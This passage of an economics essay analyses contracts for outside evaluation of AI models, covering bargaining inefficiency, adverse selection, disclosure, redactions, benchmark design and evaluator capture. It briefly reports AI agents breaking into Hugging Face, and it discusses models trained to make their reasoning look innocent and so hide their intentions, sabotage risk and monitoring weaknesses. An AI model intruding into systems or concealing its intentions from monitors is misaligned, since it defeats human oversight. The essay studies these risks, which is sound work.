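Half the time *v* exceeds *c*, and when it does, the average difference is 1/3. An efficient contract would therefore yield 1/6 per negotiation on average, counting negotiations that rightly end without a deal. The worst-off types here are a developer with a cost of 1 and an evaluator with a value of 0. Neither can expect any gain, so neither will pay an entry fee, and the outside subsidy has to cover the whole shortfall. The formula gives

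∫₀¹ *t*(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The subsidy is as large as the entire gain it makes possible. At $400,000 per unit, someone would have to contribute about $67,000 per negotiation.

Without that money, some worthwhile deals have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example, under any bargaining procedure, the average gain (*v* − *c*) among completed deals must be at least 1/2. Completing every worthwhile deal gives an average of only 1/3. Giving up the deals with the smallest gains raises the average while sacrificing the least total gain. If the parties complete only deals with a gain of at least *k*, the average gain is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *k* is 1/4.

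The best contract without a subsidy therefore produces a deal only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, or $100,000. A gain of size *g* has probability density 1 − *g*, so the expected total is

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64,

with *g* running from 1/4 to 1. This is about 84% of the efficient 1/6. The parties lose 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the gains, because the deals they lose are the least valuable ones.

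A broker could cause more worthwhile deals to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider an intermediary that controls the trade and maximises its own profit. In this example, it arranges a deal only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2. An agency that matched evaluators with developers and profited from the difference between their prices would have the same incentive to restrict access.

| Rule in the uniform example | Deal goes ahead when | Share of worthwhile deals completed | Expected gain | Share of efficient gain |
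|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with a subsidy of 1/6 | *v* ≥ *c* | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best contract without a subsidy | *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4 | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* ≤ 1/2 ≤ *v* | 50% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | *v* − *c* ≥ 1/2 | 25% | 1/12, including the broker's profit | 50% |

The loss varies with the probabilities, but it has a limit. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best contract without a subsidy always captures at least half of the efficient gain, provided the cost and the value are independent. In some cases it captures hardly more than half. Designing the best contract requires knowing exactly how likely each cost and value is. No developer or evaluator knows that about the other, so a real contract could capture less than half.

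### The double auction

In the uniform example, a simple bargaining procedure does as well as the best contract. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses this procedure, a double auction in which buyer and seller each submit a sealed offer. If the evaluator's offer is at least the developer's asking price, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise there is no deal.

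Neither party offers its true figure. An evaluator that raises its offer slightly is more likely to get a deal, but it also pays more in every deal that it would have got anyway. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* works out the balance between these two effects, on the assumption that each party's offer rises in a straight line with its true figure. Suppose that the developer asks for

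2*c*/3 + 1/4.

Its asking price is then equally likely to be anything from 1/4 to 11/12. Let *b* be the evaluator's offer. Raising *b* by a small amount *d* makes a deal more likely by 3*d*/2, and each deal gained this way is worth *v* − *b*. The higher offer also adds *d*/2 to the price in all the other deals, whose probability is 3(*b* − 1/4)/2. The two effects cancel when

*v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2,

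which gives an offer of

*b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

The same calculation for the developer gives the asking price assumed at the start, so neither party can do better by changing its strategy. The offer is at least the asking price when 2*v*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*c*/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4, the same rule as in the best contract without a subsidy.

An evaluator that values access at $300,000 offers about $233,000. A developer with a cost of $100,000 asks for about $167,000, and they settle on $200,000. If the developer's cost is $240,000, however, it asks for $260,000, which is more than the evaluator's offer, so the deal fails even though it would have created $60,000 of value.

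The double auction's rules alone don't ensure even this result, because it also depends on what each party expects the other to do. The auction has many other equilibria, or pairs of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. In one family, both parties insist on the same price and reject any other. They obtain 75% of the efficient gain if that price is 1/2, but almost never trade if it is 0 or 1.

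The parties must also be willing to end the talks if their sealed offers don't produce a deal. As Ausubel and colleagues point out, in 7/32 of all negotiations the sealed offers reveal a worthwhile deal that the rules forbid. In the example with the $240,000 cost, both sides could work out from the offers that a deal would benefit them both, and they would be tempted to reopen the talks. But if they expect a second round, they will make tougher offers in the first.

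The theorem also applies to bargaining over several rounds. Ausubel and colleagues extend it to parties that discount the future at the same rate, with delay taking the place of refusal. A late deal is worth less, and the possibility of delay limits how much the parties exaggerate. In access deals, a review intended to inform a release decision loses much of its value if the contract is signed after the release.

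### From the average to a single negotiation

The theorem concerns how a contract performs across all the costs and values the parties might have, so it does not imply that any particular deal will fail. In the uniform example, only deals with small gains fail. An evaluator who values access at $350,000 and a developer whose cost is $50,000 reach agreement both under the best contract and in the linear equilibrium of the double auction.

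The agreements of October and November 2026 are therefore not evidence against the theorem, which is consistent with many deals being made. A refusal such as Anthropic's in September doesn't confirm the theorem either, because an observer would need to know both *v* and *c* to tell whether the lost deal was worthwhile.

The 84% figure also excludes the public benefit of a review, which can be large even when the two parties gain little. Suppose the public benefit is unrelated to the parties' gains. The best contract in the uniform example completes 56% of worthwhile deals, so the public would receive only 56% of the benefit it would get under an efficient contract.

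### How well access contracts fit the assumptions

How far these assumptions describe access to AI models is again a matter of inference.

#### Do the ranges overlap?

Private information does not prevent a deal if the highest possible cost is known to be below the lowest possible value. Suppose everyone knows that access costs the developer between $50,000 and $150,000 and is worth at least $200,000 to the evaluator. Any fixed price between $150,000 and $200,000 is then acceptable to both. Tests through an API may roughly fit this case, since the developer reveals little that its customers cannot see. Embedded assessments are less likely to fit it, because the risk of leaks and the demands on staff give both sides reason to doubt that a given deal is worthwhile.

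Overlapping ranges need not prevent a worthwhile deal if only a few amounts are possible. In an example adapted from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the developer's cost is either $100,000 or $400,000, and the evaluator's value is either nothing or $300,000. A fixed price of $200,000 produces a deal in the only case where one is worthwhile. This might fit a review where everything depends on a single question, such as whether the evaluator would see one particular secret. But the theorem applies again if every amount in between has even a small probability.

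#### Does one side already know the other's figure?

The theorem needs uncertainty on both sides. If the evaluator knows the developer's cost, the parties can set the price equal to that cost. The evaluator then accepts exactly when it values access at more than the price, so the outcome is efficient.

However, the developer would have to agree to a price that leaves it no gain. If it can set the price, it will want more. Suppose its cost is known to be zero and the evaluator's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer's most profitable price is 1/2, which excludes half of the evaluators, even though all of them value access at more than it costs to provide. So private information on one side can still block worthwhile deals when the other side sets the price.

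Experience probably reduces the uncertainty. Anthropic had hosted METR for three weeks in March 2026 before they negotiated the October agreement, so it had some idea of how much staff time a visit took and how METR handled confidential material. The talks still stalled for a while over publication. A first visit reveals little about how much a damaging report would hurt the developer, and each new model comes with new confidential information to protect.

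Ausubel and colleagues note that parties who know each other's valuations, but not how much the other side loses from delay, can still trade efficiently at a price between the two valuations. The theorem therefore does not cover an evaluator's uncertainty about a developer's release date, unless the date also affects the cost of access.

#### Is access indivisible?

A developer can grant partial access, such as three weeks instead of six, or checkpoints from one training run instead of all of them. When OpenAI and METR could not agree on a broad survey of misbehaviour, they settled on a study of one training run.

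Dividing access helps avoid outright failure but does not restore efficiency. In *Bilateral Trading in Divisible Double Auctions*, Du and Zhu (2016) study two traders who state how much of a good they would exchange at each price, and find that they trade less than the efficient amount. These traders also have interdependent values, so the comparison with Myerson and Satterthwaite is not exact. If access works the same way, private information will lead to contracts that are too narrow, which are harder to spot than refusals. The METR study may be an example, or it may be all that was worth doing for now.

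*Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) gives a more pessimistic result for goods that come in several units. For a single unit, a price set from outside removes the impossibility if the aim is only to complete the deals that both parties would accept at that price. With two or more units, the impossibility returns. If each further unit is worth less to its owner, no truthful procedure can guarantee more than 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*) of the best possible gain from *M* units. For six weeks of access, with each extra week helping the evaluator less and costing the developer more, the guarantee is at most 41%. This is a worst case, and typical results could be much better.

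#### Can the parties pay each other?

The theorem assumes that money can settle any difference. Public accounts of the 2026 agreements mention no payment from an evaluator to a developer, and Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI. If the evaluator pays nothing, a developer agrees only if the review's benefits to it exceed its costs. A net cost of $50,000 to the developer would block the deal even if access were worth $300,000 to the evaluator.

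The two sides can still bargain over scope, staff interviews and redactions, but these concessions are a poor substitute for cash. For example, a wider right of redaction might be worth $20,000 to the developer while reducing the value of the report by $80,000. When the parties can compensate each other only through such concessions, they may lose more than the theorem implies.

Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has. They assume instead that a richer party is willing to pay more for the good, and find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. The assumption about wealth fits a nonprofit evaluator with a tight budget well. The condition on private information is doubtful, however, because a developer's fear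 of leaks depends heavily on what its secrets are.

#### Can the parties walk away?

Either party can usually walk away, but doing so may harm it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised deep access for outside evaluators, and either company would have embarrassed itself by refusing to negotiate afterwards. Such pressure loosens the participation constraint. In the uniform example, an entry fee of 1/12 from each party would replace the subsidy of 1/6. If one unit is worth $400,000, efficient trade becomes possible without outside money when each side would lose at least $33,000, in reputation or otherwise, by refusing to take part.

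For this to work, the penalty must fall on a party that refuses to take part in the procedure, not one that takes part and finds a deal not worthwhile, but the public can rarely tell which has happened. A developer under pressure to sign something may also offer a narrow agreement and call it embedded access. It then avoids embarrassment while giving up little, and the pressure has not made the deal more efficient.

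#### Would competition help?

The problem nearly disappears in large markets. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result that, in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the inefficiency shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of traders on each side. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes another solution, which the economist Preston McAfee proposed in 1992. The organiser cancels the least valuable trade when necessary and uses the offers from that trade to set prices for everyone else.

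Neither remedy suits access to a particular model. Only OpenAI can let anyone examine its unreleased models, and few organisations are qualified to do embedded work. With one developer and one evaluator, only one trade is possible, so cancelling the least valuable trade means that no trade takes place.

#### Are the two figures independent and private?

Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may be possible when the types are correlated, because each party's own figure then gives a clue to the other's. Some correlation is likely in access deals, since an especially capable model tends to contain more valuable secrets, which raises *c*, and to be more worth examining, which raises *v*. But the contracts that exploit correlation generally rely on large payments that depend on what the other side reports, and few nonprofits could risk them. The assumption of private values is even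 harder to defend, because the developer may know of flaws that the evaluator does not.

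## What the developer knows about its model: refusals, redactions and adverse selection

A flaw that only the developer knows about raises both the developer's cost of granting access and the value of that access to the evaluator. Economists call such values interdependent, and they violate the assumption of private values. The evaluator does not know what access is worth to it when it makes an offer, and a developer's willingness to accept suggests that there is little to find.

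### Which developers accept an offer

George Akerlof described the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as his example. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers both the average quality and the price, and the market may eventually disappear. Economists call this adverse selection. William Samuelson analysed it for a single buyer and a single seller in *Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (1984).

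Applying the idea to access is an inference that requires some assumptions. Suppose access costs the developer *x*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 and is higher when the model's hidden flaws are worse. Access is worth 1.5*x* to the evaluator. The developer knows *x* but cannot prove it, and the evaluator knows only the probabilities.

Every deal is worthwhile, since access costs the developer *x* and is worth 1.5*x* to the evaluator, but the evaluator loses money on average with any positive offer. If it offers *p*, only developers with *x* below *p* accept. Those developers have an average cost of *p*/2, so access to their models is worth only 0.75*p* on average. If one unit is $400,000, an offer of $200,000 attracts developers with costs below $200,000. Their average cost is $100,000, so access is worth $150,000 on average and the evaluator loses $50,000 per deal.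 A lower offer reduces the average loss but doesn't eliminate it. Every developer accepts an offer of 1, but access is then worth only 0.75 on average. The evaluator therefore offers nothing, and the parties forgo an average gain of 1/4, or $100,000 per negotiation.

A more elaborate contract does no better. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability of a deal when the developer's cost is *x*. As in the private-values case, keeping the developer honest means leaving low-cost types better off than high-cost types. Averaged over all types, this advantage comes to at least

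∫ *x* *q*(*x*) d*x*,

while the deals create only half as much, ∫ 0.5*x* *q*(*x*) d*x*. The evaluator would have to cover the difference, so it takes part only if there are no deals at all. In the earlier example with private values, the best contract without a subsidy captured 84% of the possible gain. Here it captures none.

This extreme result depends on the numbers. If access were worth more than twice what it cost the developer, the evaluator would profit on average by offering 1, and every developer would accept. Public evidence of serious flaws can also make a deal possible. If both sides know that *x* is at least 1/3, its average is 2/3, so access is worth 1 on average and the evaluator breaks even by offering 1. An incident can provide such evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, evaluators could be confident that an investigation would find something of interest.

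The parties could also set the price after the review. If the review reliably revealed *x*, a price of 1.25*x* would leave both better off. But the developer would earn more if its model had worse flaws, an incentive an evaluator would not want to create.

Evaluators do not appear to pay developers under the 2026 agreements, so the more practical concern is which systems developers choose to show. A developer may agree to a review because it wants a reputation for openness. If it gets about the same credit whatever it opens up, it will prefer to show the systems where exposure would do it the least harm. An evaluator that may study only one training run should therefore ask how the developer chose it. A developer can steer evaluators away only from flaws it knows about or suspects, so Anthropic could not have steered METR away from the weakness in its monitoring that it had not yet discovered.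 A developer that wants help with a known flaw may even choose to show the affected system, so the parties' terms for repair matter too.

### When readers take a refusal as bad news

The developer in the lemons example cannot prove that its model is sound. A credible published review can provide that proof, and customers, investors and regulators may then reward the developer. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed how strong this incentive can be.

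Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the developer knows it, and a review would reveal it exactly. The developer's reward equals the quality readers expect. Readers cannot tell apart the developers that refuse a review, so they assume each one's model has the average quality of that group.

If every developer refused, readers would assume a quality of 0.5. Any developer with a better model would gain by agreeing to a review. The average among those still refusing would then fall to 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would agree too, and so on. Eventually, only the developer with the worst model would have no reason to agree. This process, known as unravelling, happens without a law requiring disclosure.

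Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982). Let a review cost every developer *k*. A developer of quality *t* receives *t* − *k* if it agrees. If it is the best of those that refuse, readers assign it the group's average of *t*/2. It is indifferent when

*t* − *k* = *t*/2, or *t* = 2*k*.

If a review costs 0.1, the worst 20% of developers refuse it, and readers assign them a quality of 0.1. If it costs 0.5, all developers refuse, because even one with a perfect model would net only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is no more than the quality readers would assume without a review.

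*k* is the cost of a review divided by how much more the best reputation is worth to a developer than the worst. If that difference is $5 million, a $500,000 review gives *k* = 0.1, and a $2.5 million review would lead every developer to refuse. Cheaper reviews therefore make refusals rarer and more damaging to the developers that still refuse.

In this example, the developers that refuse are the ones whose models most need examining. Readers learn that those models are poor, but no evaluator finds out what is wrong with them. The reviews that take place raise some reputations and lower others without changing the average, and together they cost 0.08 per developer. They are worth it only if someone acts on the findings, for example by fixing a flaw or choosing a safer model.

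#### Innocent refusals

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) objected that silence need not mean bad news, because investors often cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report. A developer's refusal to grant access is at least as ambiguous. The model's release may be too close, the evaluator may have failed a security check, or the developer may not have suitable staff available.

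To see how much difference this makes, suppose that reviews cost nothing and that a share *h* of developers cannot agree to one for reasons unrelated to quality. The other developers refuse if their quality is below some level *t*. At that level, a developer's own quality must equal the average among all those that refuse, innocent or not:

*t* = [*h*/2 + (1 − *h*)*t*²/2] / [*h* + (1 − *h*)*t*].

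The solution is *t* = √*h*/(1 + √*h*). If a quarter of developers have innocent reasons to refuse (*h* = 1/4), the worst third of the rest also refuse (*t* = 1/3). Half of all refusals are then innocent, and readers assign every refusing developer a quality of 1/3. Even if only 1% of developers have innocent reasons, about 9% of the rest also refuse, because readers cannot tell the two groups apart.

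For this reason, it is hard to tell why Anthropic refused to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few weeks later, so a general wish to hide problems is a less likely explanation. Anthropic may still have been worried about that particular model or about timing.

Unravelling also happens only if readers know about refusals. An evaluator that a developer has privately turned down may say nothing because it hopes to be invited later. The refusal then has no consequences for the developer.

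Agreeing to a shallow review also proves little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who classify the access given to evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities, point out that many evaluators get limited access to the model, little information and little time. A developer with a flawed model can accept such a review and still look sound. Developers also choose their reviewers, which concerns experts, according to Reuters. A developer that expects a lenient reviewer risks little by agreeing to a review.

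### What readers can infer from a redaction

A redaction is a limited refusal that lets the evaluator see the material but withholds it from the public. If readers can see where a passage was removed, and know that the developer could have left it in, they may suspect that it was unfavourable, which gives the developer a reason to publish harmless passages. But the developer loses nothing by removing criticism if readers cannot see the gap.

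An evaluator's right to say that the developer removed something therefore matters even if the evaluator cannot describe what was removed. But Dye's objection applies strongly here, because trade secrets occur in flattering passages as well as unflattering ones. Suppose a quarter of the passages in a report contain genuine secrets, whether or not they flatter the developer. By the same calculation as before, the developer could also remove the least favourable third of the remaining passages, and readers could not tell which removals protected secrets. They could learn more from someone independent who has read the missing passages and can say whether the developer's stated reasons are true.

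Readers also need to know the contract's terms, because a report with no visible gaps may be complete, or the contract may have barred the evaluator from mentioning redactions. Under the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, readers could not tell which was the case unless OpenAI allowed the evaluator to explain.

METR was able to describe what was redacted from its GPT-5 report. Lucas Sato, writing on METR's behalf in an online forum, said the published version left out details of a checklist that METR had asked OpenAI to complete, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had given to OpenAI. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. A list like this reveals few secrets and lets readers judge which parts of the report might be affected.

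Readers guess when they have little information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi wondered why Anthropic had held back a model he calls "Model 2". He suggested that it might be specialised for internal work, or too capable or dangerous to release. An evaluator that knew the answer could have told readers which kind of reason applied without describing the model.

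### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that might later arise under Anthropic's own safety policy. It covers the risk of a model acting against human intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

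METR had both the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered what kind of material was redacted, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

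METR found that the redactions were small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. It confirmed that the published report marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest was intact. METR identified the only redactions material to its assessment as those concerning how much more computation had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a sentence or two telling readers that it had shared this information with METR. METR considered it appropriate to redact the details themselves, though it could not verify the computation estimates.

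#### A developer that was wrong about its own model

METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look innocent, since a model trained that way might hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

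In the disclosure models, developers know the quality of their own AI models, but here Anthropic did not know an important fact about its own. An evaluator's questions can therefore produce information that neither side had and that no one could have inferred from the developer's silence. But the public cannot read Anthropic's answers to the checklist. METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

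#### Five marked redactions

The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR broadly accepted these reasons, but it said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. It also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

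METR concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. This is much more informative than a redaction alone, since a reader who trusts METR need not assume the worst. However, the reader must rely on METR's judgement and on METR having been free to disagree publicly.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public report. Some answers made METR drop an objection, while others eased one concern but raised another. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. That made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered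 mistakes.

#### Evidence withheld without a redaction

A developer can leave a great deal out of a report without visible redactions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, noted no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But Anthropic's section relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster AI progress, and a staff survey. METR saw some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

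If a rule covers only marked redactions, a developer can avoid questions about deleted passages by leaving the material out of its first draft and publishing a summary instead. The evaluator would also need a right to comment on omissions.

In its survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic followed up with the five who initially gave answers other than "unlikely", then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. According to METR's fuller account, the more accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one never answered the question directly.

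In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sceptical readers would treat a missing answer as unfavourable, and readers in Dye's model would treat it as ambiguous. Anthropic treated it as favourable. Readers could not have corrected this, because only someone with access to the individual responses could know an answer was missing. Because METR had objected, it expected a correction from Anthropic and prepared an updated review on that basis.

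#### Criticism under a veto

METR's reviews were subject to Anthropic's approval. Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review. In the two reviews of spring 2026, it could redact sensitive information and also veto publication, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. METR could disclose whether redactions had occurred. In March, it reworded one minor point to reveal less about the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and told readers about the rewording. Even this much disclosure has a drawback for the developer, because competitors can learn from it which subject is sensitive.

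Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto harder to use, because outsiders would have noticed if the promised review never appeared. They could not have known the reason, but their suspicion alone would have done Anthropic some harm.

In May, METR published its judgement that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support the report's conclusion. Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR reported no redactions. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism of its reasoning, but weaker evidence about how it would have handled a seriously damaging result, because METR agreed in all three reviews that the risks in question were low or very low. In May, METR agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of the feared abilities.

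In its October 2026 agreement with METR, Anthropic gave up the veto. METR's *Updates* lists two further reviews of sections of the company's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November.

### Testing a developer that knows more

The developer may also know more than the evaluator about what the evaluator should look for. Truong, Wang and colleagues study this problem in *Strategic Evaluation* for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare their models. In their setup, the evaluator wants a model to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high score and may know of important tasks that the evaluator does not.

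It has been proved that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society. The developer trains for the published tasks and has no reason to care about the others. For any such set, one can construct an omitted task important enough that a different model would have been better. This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that every public benchmark leads developers to build a worse model for society.

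Truong and colleagues then let the evaluator draw a single task at random from those it knows and keep its list secret. The developer now prepares for everything it thinks might be on the list, including tasks the evaluator has never heard of. They show that society's loss is at most

4*B* × *d*,

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The distance *d* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the tasks' true importance. With scores between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.05, the loss is at most 0.2. It disappears if the developer believes that the evaluator tests for everything in proportion to its importance.

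The method works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. It cannot encourage work on a danger that the developer has not thought of either. It also wears off, since each round of testing reveals something about the evaluator's list. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, out of *N* tasks in total, the limit on the loss becomes

4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*).

With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the limit is about 0.36*B* after ten rounds. After 34 rounds it exceeds *B*, the largest possible loss, so it no longer guarantees anything. Testing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier.

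An evaluator can counter the leak by finding out what it has missed, for instance from incident reports, and changing its tests accordingly. Truong and colleagues prove that regular correction shrinks the loss over time, though some loss remains, depending on how precisely the evaluator fills the gaps. They also ran simulations based on 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions. The simulated evaluator knew 90 of 400 tasks, covering four of eight underlying skills. Without correction, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The simulations test the mathematics but not how companies behave, because no real developer took part.

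An agreement that lists every model, document and employee in advance resembles a fixed test, though Truong and colleagues do not discuss access contracts. Apollo's access at OpenAI, limited to agreed claims, models and periods, is partly fixed in this way. An evaluator could instead choose at random, and at short notice, which logs to read or which staff to interview. The analogy is imperfect because preparing for a benchmark usually improves the model at something, whereas preparing for an inspection may only mean tidying the records.

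A random request is also harder to refuse without raising suspicion if the evaluator can publish the refusal, as Transluce can. The developer could not have known which log the evaluator would pick, and if it refused several requests on one subject, readers could infer where the problem might be.

Secrecy has a drawback for the evaluator too, because readers cannot check a test they cannot see. The evaluator can publish its tasks afterwards, but it then needs new ones, and adding them can be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year.

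## What the evaluator knows about its own work: skill, effort and payment

Even when an evaluator publishes its tests, readers do not know how carefully its staff studied the results or whether more skilled people would have noticed more. The evaluator knows this far better than anyone else, and it may be working for a developer that would prefer a less thorough evaluation.

### How little a clean report proves

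When an evaluator finds a flaw, the developer can usually confirm that it is real, so the finding is good evidence of effort. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose half of all systems have a serious flaw, which a thorough review finds 80% of the time and a shallow one 20% of the time. Thorough reviews then produce clean reports for 60% of systems, and shallow reviews for 90%. A system with a clean report still has a 17% chance of being flawed if the review was thorough, and a 44% chance if it was shallow. A reader who cannot tell which kind of review was done does not know which figure applies.

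The developer knows a little more about the evaluator's work than the public does. It sees how many hours the evaluator works and what the evaluator requests, but hours do not measure skill, and the developer cannot identify flaws that both sides have missed. Evaluators sometimes disclose their limits voluntarily, as METR did in its 2025 review for Anthropic, but readers depend on them to do so.

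A developer that wants to repair its model should prefer a thorough evaluator, while one that mainly wants good publicity should prefer a shallow one. The same company may want a thorough review for its engineers and a lenient one for the public. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, a reputation for leniency can bring in work. An evaluator can be lenient without lying by accepting a narrow scope, running fewer tests or wording its conclusions cautiously.

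### Why a certifier might reveal almost nothing

Economists study this problem in markets with certifiers, organisations that examine sellers' goods and tell buyers about their quality. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, in a class of markets, the best policy for a certifier without competitors is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

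To see why, suppose quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and examinations cost nothing. If the certifier charges a fee *p* to publish a seller's exact quality, only sellers with quality above 2*p* pay it, as in Jovanovic's disclosure model. The most profitable fee is 0.25. Half the sellers pay it, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per seller.

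If the certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, buyers learn nothing from it about quality. But if buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless, certified goods sell for their average quality, 0.5, so every seller will pay up to 0.5 for a certificate. The certifier then earns four times as much as before.

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out two limits of this result. Certification in Lizzeri's market only redistributes money, because the goods would sell without it, and the certifier must charge one price for all certificates. If it can charge more for better ones, full disclosure is always among its most profitable policies. For AI evaluation that remedy is worse than the problem, because the AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out a fee that is higher for a better verdict. Competition between certifiers is safer,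 and Lizzeri shows that it can lead them to reveal everything.

Nonprofit evaluators do not maximise profit, so the theory does not predict that METR or Transluce will publish uninformative reports. But it does mean that strong demand for reviews does not prove they are informative. A bare statement that a review took place comes close to Lizzeri's certificate. Established certifiers also withhold detail. According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratory issues pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact test results confidential.

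Certification is more useful when sellers can respond by improving their goods. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that a certifier raises efficiency in this case, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

A certifier may also lie for money, which economists call capture. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004; journal version 2005) examines whether fear for its reputation can keep a certifier honest. In the model, a new seller arrives each period, and the certifier can offer it a false top grade in return for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after using the good and never again trust a certifier that has lied.

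Take the fee of 0.25 from the example above. Sellers with quality below 0.5 do not pay for an honest certificate, so their goods sell for 0.25, the average of that group. With a false top grade, such a seller would get 1, so it would pay a bribe of up to 0.75. Honest work earns the certifier 0.125 per period. It therefore stays honest only if its future business is worth at least six periods' profit. Strausz's general condition is

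δ ≥ λ(1 − *p*) / [λ(1 − *p*) + (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)],

where *c* here stands for the cost of an examination and δ for the value today of a dollar earned next period. λ is the share of each bribed dollar that actually benefits the certifier. It is below 1 when the bribe takes an indirect form. Strausz mentions Arthur Andersen, the accountant of the energy company Enron, which allegedly received lucrative additional work in exchange for favourable audits.

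A certifier may have to charge more than the profit-maximising fee to stay honest. With a higher fee, fewer sellers buy certificates, so the uncertified goods are better on average and sell for more. A low-quality seller then gains less from a false grade and offers a smaller bribe.

Honesty is also easier to sustain when a single certifier has all the business, because it has more to lose than each of several small ones would. Letting a developer choose among many evaluators might lead them to reveal more, as Lizzeri's result suggests, but it would also give each evaluator less reason to resist pressure.

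Buyers in Strausz's model always find out the truth, but readers of AI evaluations often will not, because an AI model can have a dangerous flaw for years without causing an incident. If only one lie in ten were discovered, the certifier in the example would need future business worth sixty periods' profit to stay honest. Reputation should therefore do more to keep evaluators honest in tests for common failures than in tests for rare catastrophes. The bribe could also be an invitation to study the next model, which an evaluator that wants to do so may value more than a fee.

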